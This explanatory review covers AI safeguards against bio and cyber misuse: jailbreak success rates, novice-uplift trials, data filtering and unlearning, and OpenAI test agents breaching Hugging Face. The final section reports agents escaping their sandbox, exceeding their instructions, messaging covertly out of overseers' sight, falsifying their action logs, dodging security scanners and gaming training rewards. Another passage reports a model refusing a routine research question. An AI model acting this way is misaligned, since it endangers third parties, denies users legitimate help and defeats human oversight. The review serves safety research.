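Zhu and colleagues tested each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models protected by Constitutional Classifiers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Davies and colleagues' automated attack, evaded the classifier 92–100% of the time. It lowered the model's accuracy on the science questions by less than 5%, and by about 2% on Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. The next best jailbreak evaded the classifier 84% of the time on two of the models and lowered accuracy by 10–14%. Some elaborate codes also evaded the classifier often, but they lowered the model's performance by about a third.

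A better classifier may not force attackers to accept less accurate answers. Across 135 variants of the automated attack, Zhu and colleagues found no relation between how well a variant evaded the classifier and how much it reduced the model's accuracy (r = −0.07). They suspect that the attack misleads the classifier but leaves the question intact, so the model can still answer it.

OpenAI got a similar result when it tested its own strongest jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose success on hacking tasks barely dropped. The small loss is therefore less likely to be specific to Claude or to multiple-choice questions.

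### Longer tasks

Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks lowered a model's performance far more when it worked as an agent than when it answered single questions. They tested a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training on 30 open-ended biology tasks, in which it searched the web and delegated work to other copies of itself. Its average score was 58.6% without a jailbreak. With nine of the jailbreaks, adapted for agents, the score fell by an average of 40%, to about 35%.

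Zhu and colleagues call this result preliminary. A real attacker would need to keep the agent's work disguised throughout, or a monitor would notice it. The five coded jailbreaks kept only 27.5% to 76.5% of the agent's turns in code, so a monitor would probably have caught many of the runs. An attacker who designed a jailbreak for agents from the start might also lose much less performance. Losses from individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the automated attack's poor results to how they adapted it.

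Other evidence suggests that the 40% figure does not apply to agents in general. The hacking tasks in OpenAI's test also required many steps, and the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks let GPT-5.6 carry out long cybersecurity tasks with no apparent loss of skill. How much skill a model loses on long tasks when its safeguards are bypassed seems to depend heavily on how well the attacker has tailored the bypass to the task.

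### What remains of the argument from the tax

Studies from 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether jailbreaks reduce performance less in stronger models, but they tested different ranges of capability. The largest model that Nikolić and colleagues tested in 2025, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 82.8% on WMDP Bio. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2026, scored 82.2%. The loss in performance may therefore start to shrink only in models that score above roughly that level. The jailbreaks also differed. In several of the 2025 jailbreaks that reduced performance most, another AI model rewrote or translated the request, while Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates.

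The newer study covers only one company's models, and it assumes that a jailbreak affects answers to harmless biology questions in the same way as answers to harmful ones. All four authors work for Anthropic, which makes the models and classifiers they tested. The main finding, that a successful bypass of Anthropic's best model gives an attacker nearly all of the model's abilities, is uncomfortable for the company but also strengthens the case for its classifiers.

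The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, matters most in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. A loss on each answer compounds over a long project. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapons project needs ten correct answers and that an unguarded model would get them all right. If a jailbreak makes a third of the answers wrong at random, the chance of getting all ten right is about 2%. If it makes one in fifty wrong, the chance is about 82%. A developer who assumed the larger loss from tests on an older model, when the new model's loss was the smaller one, would greatly underestimate the risk.

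Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for the most capable models not assume that jailbreaks meaningfully reduce a model's capability. A developer who wants to claim such a reduction should measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. Without that measurement, the developer has to assume that an attacker who gets past the safeguards can use the model's full capability. The safety case then depends on blocking harmful requests, catching the users who make them, and the difficulty of acting on the answers.

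### Novices in a laboratory

Getting from a correct answer on a screen to a successful experiment can be very difficult. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the participants were in much the same position as a user who had bypassed those filters with no drawbacks.

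The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 153 participants. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks were harmless but together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

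The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.76).

This result is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

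The more detailed results slightly favour the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have had no effect or helped usefully, but it is unlikely to have tripled success.

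How participants used the models helps explain why the gain was not larger. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, mistakes that a novice would struggle to spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have produced a larger gain.

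The trial's outcome surprised people who study the subject. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. On average, they predicted 12% success without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's researchers wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

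### Novices at a screen

In another study from February 2026, AI models of the same generation helped novices a great deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. All the work took place on a computer, and participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47, who could program, each did coding and design tasks either with AI or without it.

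AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The study's headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", compares odds rather than accuracy rates. Experts answered four of the question sets without AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On molecular biology questions, the models scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%. Much of the models' ability was therefore missing from the novices' answers, even though the task involved no physical work.

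The novices with AI did no better than those without it on one long virology task. Both groups had received the key research paper, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed much of the models' advantage because nobody had to find the relevant research. An omission in the instructions makes this result less certain than the others.

The study also reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information despite safeguards, but this figure is weaker than it sounds. Participants wrote free-form notes after each task, and the suggested questions did not ask about safeguards. An AI model then searched the notes for complaints about safeguards, and the 89.6% are the participants whose notes contained none. Some of them may have met a refusal and not mentioned it, and others may never have asked for anything that a safeguard was meant to block.

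In the same study, Zhang and colleagues gave the long virology task directly to four models, and two refused most or all of the prompts. The novices could switch to another model when one refused, as the Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos logs did. The 89.6% figure is evidence that safeguards rarely frustrated these users, but it does not measure how often the safeguards worked.

### Why both results can hold

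Novices in the computer-based study had to find an answer, while those in the laboratory study also had to carry out the steps by hand, notice when something had gone wrong and succeed at several tasks in a row. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

A large gain in knowledge can lead to only a small gain in final success. For example, suppose a project succeeds only if a person finds the right plan and then carries it out. Suppose also that AI raises the chance of finding the plan from 5% to 17%, but people with the right plan carry it out only 30% of the time, with or without AI. Success rises from 1.5% to 5.1%. With 77 people in each group, that is about one success without AI and four with it, a difference a trial could easily miss.

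Chance probably doesn't fully explain why the models seem to have helped less in the laboratory than at the screen. Few people succeeded in the laboratory, but even the upper end of Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task there, a 2.62-fold gain, is below the 3.5-fold gain at the screen.

Work by the UK AI Security Institute gives more reason for concern. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with the internet alone. This fits the large gain on desk-based tasks, though the institute also tested in a laboratory whether plans were feasible. It found that models were better than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed, and that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.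 Only a comparison group can show how much the model contributed to the novices' success.

Both novice studies used models from mid-2025, and later models are considerably stronger. AI companies' tests do not always show how much these later models help novices. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, with help from either its own model, Beam, or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The plans written with Beam scored lower. This comparison indicates whether Beam adds to the risk from an existing model, but not how much more either model helps than an internet search, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

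Such trials are slow compared with the pace of new releases. Four leading models came out while the 153 novices were at work. The trial's co-author at METR proposes running one about every six months. He says the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than at least one major set of biology test questions. He also argues that companies should build and test their safeguards before a trial finds a dangerous effect, because good classifiers take months to develop.

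## Removing dangerous knowledge instead of blocking answers

An attacker who bypasses a model's safeguards can use nearly all of its knowledge, so some developers try to remove the dangerous part. They can filter it out of the training data or try to delete it after training, which is called unlearning. Removal matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Safeguards on a model that anyone can download

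A company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, as the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) points out. The company's classifiers and account bans also stop working, because users can run the model themselves.

A small amount of retraining (further training on chosen text) or a single edit is enough to remove a model's refusals, according to *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026). Some developers have built safeguards that resist harmful retraining, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers can get past these without retraining the model, because it already contains the harmful knowledge.

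In July 2026, the British and American government testing bodies examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Moonshot has since published the weights.

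A developer can at least measure the worst case before release. In August 2025, OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below "High" for biological risk. Such a result can justify releasing a fairly weak model, but the test doesn't make a strong model safe to release.

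### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dangerous biology knowledge could be kept out of an open-weight model even when someone tries to retrain it. The researchers used "proxy" knowledge, which is harmless in itself but related to what someone would need to make a biological weapon. They measured it with WMDP-Bio, one of the multiple-choice question sets that Zhu and colleagues used to test jailbroken models.

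The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant. That came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which flagged documents to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

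Used alone, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a varied test set, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share is probably higher in ordinary web text, where relevant documents are rarer.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more question-and-answer examples. The "strong" filter removed every flagged document from both parts. The "weak" filter did the same for the web text, but in the second part it removed only the flagged documents that the classifier also marked as relevant. The models were otherwise identical, so the researchers could attribute differences in their scores to the filtering.

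WMDP-Bio in its original form did not reliably measure knowledge, because someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that presented the options separately and checked which one the model gave the highest probability.

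| Model | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, options scored separately | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

When each answer option was scored separately, both filtered models scored close to what guessing would achieve. On the multiple-choice test, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, although some of that may come from clues in the options. Filtering barely hurt their general scores. The model with the weak filter had a higher average, but almost all of the gain came from one reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

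Anthropic got a smaller effect when it filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's measurable knowledge of these subjects. Most ordinary abilities showed no significant loss.

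Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be misleading. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so they used it only to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. With this second check, filtering slightly raised the model's score on harmful questions, probably because the real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

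### How much retraining restores the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on 24,453 papers about the missing subject, including papers that the writers of the test questions had used. The retraining lasted about 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work.

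The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activations when a forbidden subject comes up. Circuit breaking failed after only a little of the same retraining. It failed even when they retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did nothing to restore the filtered models' knowledge.

Filtering therefore lasted much longer than circuit breaking, but 305 million tokens is still not much. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such retraining run would cost about $50 in rented computing, and reversing the safeguard less than $100. The original training took more than 1,000 times as many GPU-hours.

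The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think getting this data may be the real obstacle, because the WMDP question sets and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, because it includes writing the questions, which an attacker would not need, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. But an attacker would still have to know which papers to choose, and the most dangerous details may not be in any of them.

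### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what the filter had removed.

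O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. This is a good answer for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a long project, in which the model might find, compare and apply many papers that a novice could not follow.

Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But combining retraining with abstracts in the prompt defeated every defence tested, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

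### Deleting knowledge after training

Unlearning appeals to developers because they can apply it to a finished model instead of paying to train a new one. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the aim of unlearning as a model that behaves as if it had never seen the unwanted data. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model further so that dangerous text produces random activations while other text produces the usual ones.

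A low score after unlearning may mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model no longer shows it. To find out which, researchers can retrain the model on text that does not contain the answers. If its score recovers, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Unlearned models often regain the removed knowledge when they are retrained. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), researchers retrained unlearned models for 200 steps of eight examples each. Retraining on Wikipedia text alone restored the original WMDP-Bio scores of models treated with earlier methods, including RMU. The researchers' own method resisted retraining on Wikipedia text better, but it failed when models were retrained on related biology papers. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that retraining on biology texts could also bring back knowledge of cybersecurity, which those texts are unlikely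 to have taught.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. After modest retraining, accuracy on dangerous biology and cybersecurity questions rose by 27 percentage points in the model treated with RMU and by 30 points in one treated with a variant of RMU. Some other unlearned models recovered very little, but only because the unlearning had also ruined them for ordinary use. Tests of unlearning therefore have to include ordinary tasks to distinguish secure models from broken ones.

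*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* tested several removal methods on factual recall and on running code. A method had to resist retraining, still work after the model's refusals were removed, and spare useful skills. None met all three conditions.

### Newer ways to filter

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

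The same experiments showed that a model ignorant of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it, which had been in doubt. After refusal training, the model with the medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and refused few others. The document-filtered model did much worse and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

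However, retraining quickly restored the ability to predict medical text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how many tokens of medical articles a filtered model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. A document-filtered model with about one billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens. Adding RMU raised this to 150,000, and filtering individual words raised it to 230,000.

These numbers are far below the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used, but Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts. A model may learn the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it learns the facts.

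Glarou and Jaggi's own method combines filtering with training steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text, one after every 50 ordinary steps. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. On medical exam questions, though, the advantage over word-level filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack. O'Brien and colleagues had earlier tried to strengthen their filter by adding false biology documents, but this often raised scores on the dangerous questions.

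Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary language. These models can help design medicines, but also new pathogens. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions of other proteins. Most of this loss came from one virus family, the retroviruses. Filtering barely changed the largest model's results when it predicted the effects of mutations in the family that includes influenza.

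Retraining on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with three billion parameters, this cost $47 to $79. The sequences are easy to find because they come from a public database. This matters because some developers have cited filtering as a reason their models are safe to publish, as the UK institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

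### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of knowledge, so a developer that wants one version for vetted virologists and another for everyone else would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper approach called GRAM, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

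For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to each layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, it uses its general knowledge to predict the text, but training mainly updates the virology module. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of the model's virology knowledge.

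Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Because each module can be on or off, one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module removed knowledge nearly as well as filtering the data out before training, and resisted retraining about as well. A model treated with an unlearning method instead recovered to nearly the level of the unfiltered model when retrained.

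GRAM also works better than ordinary filtering when labels are incomplete. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, ordinary filtering left the unlabelled dangerous text in the training data. GRAM kept all its modules active on unlabelled text, and much of the sensitive knowledge still ended up in the right module. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), earlier work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, had found a similar advantage on a smaller scale.

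The GRAM results cover models of up to five billion parameters and measure how well those models predict text, not how well they do real tasks. Anthropic states in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer would have to delete the modules, because anyone could switch on a module included in the download.

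Moving knowledge into a removable part is harder after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to do this in models made of many specialised sub-networks. Deleting the chosen sub-networks still left 30.5 to 36.6 points of WMDP-Bio performance in the rest of the model, which the researchers had to remove in a separate step.

### Whether dangerous knowledge can be separated

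Filtering seems to work best for precise facts that appear in few documents, which is how O'Brien and colleagues explain their success with biology. They contrast such facts with general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which filtering does not reliably prevent. Filtering is harder to apply to cyber skills because many of them are ordinary programming skills. A model that can read code, find errors and test repairs has already learned much of what an attacker needs, even if the developer removed hacking manuals from its training data.

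The best available reply is that deleting GRAM's cybersecurity module did little harm to general performance. But Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted cybersecurity text, and a model could get worse at that and still be able to break into a computer. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The success with biology is therefore weak evidence that filtering would have stopped the criminals in the Talos logs.

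Even in biology, a model that reasons well might work out some of the missing facts. In the protein experiments, larger filtered models were better than smaller ones at predicting mutations in viruses they had never seen, though they gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as unfiltered models did. Roland and colleagues also found that larger filtered models were better at the removed subject than smaller ones, even though they fell further behind their unfiltered equivalents.

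Models cannot easily use reasoning to replace facts that people know only from experiments, so filtering those facts out of training data has some lasting value. It is uncertain how much value it has for the strongest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues did not train to reason at length or use tools.

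Defenders, including scientists who develop vaccines and treatments, also lose the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users a database of the missing material, since a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. GRAM would instead let the provider switch on a module for those users. Both require a provider that controls access, so neither solves the problem for open-weight models.

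Some researchers already depend on open-weight models because closed ones refuse their questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher asking six models about a routine method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while an expert colleague gave the answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 85% each. This was a single question, but stricter filtering of open-weight models could leave researchers without such answers. A laboratory could restore the missing knowledge by retraining the model on published papers, as cheaply as an attacker could.

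## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The agents were taking a hacking test with most of OpenAI's usual safeguards turned off, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI later argued that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the activity.

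### Why developers test with safeguards off

The agents were working on ExploitGym (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a set of 898 tasks based on real software flaws. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to develop a working exploit. To prove success, it submits a "flag", a secret string that normally only a successful attacker could read.

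GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the tasks with OpenAI's filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned the default filters back on, the filters blocked the model before it took any action in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, the model studied the target but made no progress towards an exploit. A developer that tested only the filtered version would have concluded that the model could not do these tasks. The unfiltered score is a better guide to what an attacker could obtain, because a good bypass leaves a model with nearly all of its capability. OpenAI uses unfiltered scores to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

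This is a reason to switch off safeguards that block hacking, but not to stop monitoring the agents, because a monitor that only observes does not change the score.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI ran each agent in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own software. Many had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages.

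The problem began in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agent tried to get online through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then.

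On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

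The agents kept their access until July 4, when their heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the store and blocked the flaw it had identified. The rebuild also erased the message board, but OpenAI says the people leading the response did not understand the board's significance. Testing resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), about 47 hours after the rebuilt store went online.

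### The break-in

The agents soon set up a new message board. On July 9, two of them separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls blocked one of these agents from connecting directly to the internet, so it went through Artifactory instead, using previously unreported weaknesses.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next day, it uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to leak some of its secrets. By that afternoon, another agent was running commands on Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its customers. Within 13 hours, the agents expanded their access from one server process to administrator-level control of several groups of servers.

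By July 13, the agents had run code on 41 production servers, taken full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also obtained production passwords and a limited amount of internal data. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. About 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' access. It reported the attack to law enforcement, then disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

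OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only because they were also attacking its own research network. A security alert on July 19 led investigators to the ExploitGym tests, which OpenAI began stopping about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

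### Which safeguards were missing and which failed

The table combines OpenAI's accounts of the safeguards during the July tests.

| Safeguard | State during the tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking work | Off | No block on exploit development |
| Production system prompt, the standing instructions that tell an agent to stay within bounds | Replaced by a shorter, more generic prompt | Less guidance about limits |
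| Automatic review of risky actions by a second model | Off | No check before the agent acted |
| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Not applied to these tests | No alert when agents wrote about cheating or hacking |
| Refusal training for cybersecurity | Reduced | Agents rarely declined |
| Network isolation | On | Agents got around it through Artifactory |
| Separation between agents | On | Agents communicated through Artifactory |
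| Security alerts | On | Staff let the June run continue; the July 19 alert came after the break-in |

OpenAI had several barriers, but two of them depended on the same service, Artifactory. It was supposed to let agents install software without reaching the internet or each other. Once the agents could misuse it, both forms of isolation failed.

The task instructions were another weak barrier. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw, and that agents often recognised they were exceeding their instructions but continued anyway. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue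 AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

### What OpenAI tested after the incident

In its technical report, OpenAI says that its production guardrails "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". It bases this on separate tests of several guardrails, not on a rerun of the whole incident with all of them switched on.

OpenAI reports that the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the high-risk answers that models gave in ExploitGym. It does not report how many answers it checked or what share the classifiers flagged.

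OpenAI then replayed some of the agents' recorded runs through automatic review. In Codex, this system has a second model examine any action that needs extra permissions. The reviewer can block the action or ask the user to confirm it. In what OpenAI calls preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions" in each run tested. OpenAI does not give the number of runs or a percentage.

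OpenAI ran a new test of the system prompt's effect, measuring how often models working on ExploitGym compromised systems outside their task. With the production prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its level under the simpler test prompts. The technical report attributes this result to the Codex set-up in one place and the ChatGPT set-up in another. It gives only the ratio between the two rates.

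OpenAI also examined its monitors for the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the version of the monitors deployed in August would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI published no false positive rate for any of these guardrails. The rates could be high, because legitimate work on ExploitGym also looks like an attack. As a hypothetical example, if 20,000 agents were running and 50 had started to misbehave, a monitor that caught 90% of those 50 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce 45 true alarms and about 200 false ones. Staff could then easily dismiss an early warning as another mistake.

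### Why detection in a replay is not a live block

The decision to continue the run after the June alert shows that detection does not always stop an agent. An earlier alert in July would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

A replay also keeps the agents' actions fixed, whereas a block in a live run changes what the agent does next. An early block could have prevented everything that followed, since the agents could not attack Hugging Face without internet access. In that case, counting the flagged actions in a replay would understate the protection.

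But the agents might also have looked for a way around the block, as they did when the network controls refused a connection. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks. One considered how to hide a stolen credential from a scanner that had rejected its files.

The agents also developed ways to falsify the record of their actions, so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. All were small tests, and the agents had to take visible steps to set them up. More extensive substitutions could mislead a reviewer that relies on the recorded commands.

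Monitoring the agents' reasoning looks more promising, because they wrote openly about cheating. However, OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to make its monitors better at finding this behaviour. If the August version includes those improvements, its success is only weak evidence that it would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

The effect of the production prompt also depends on how many agents are running. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems under the simpler prompt, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number from 1,000 to ten. Ten agents could help one another much less, but they could still start an attack. In the real incident, a single agent found the exposed credentials and the first weakness in Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others then built on its work.

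The best evidence of filters blocking a model in operation is still Wang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.5, in which the model made no progress with the filters on. This suggests that the commercial product would have refused to work on ExploitGym. However, GPT-5.5 was an earlier model, and nobody in the experiment tried to bypass the filters.

Using the same block in July would have defeated the purpose of OpenAI's test. The spreadsheet request in May contained nothing for a filter on hacking requests to block, because the task became a hacking attempt only after the agent had started work. To prevent such attempts, a safeguard has to examine the agent's actions as well as the user's request.

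The independent investigators did not assess whether the missing safeguards would have prevented the attack, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. They said, however, that the cybersecurity classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI's production guardrails would likely have greatly reduced the activity, but the evidence does not establish that they would have prevented the break-in.

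### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the environment that held the original, copied the software and received a high score. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as training went on.

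OpenAI thinks the message boards grew out of training in authorised teamwork. The company had taught its models to share work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate, and training reinforced that behaviour too. Agents could then adopt each other's goals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

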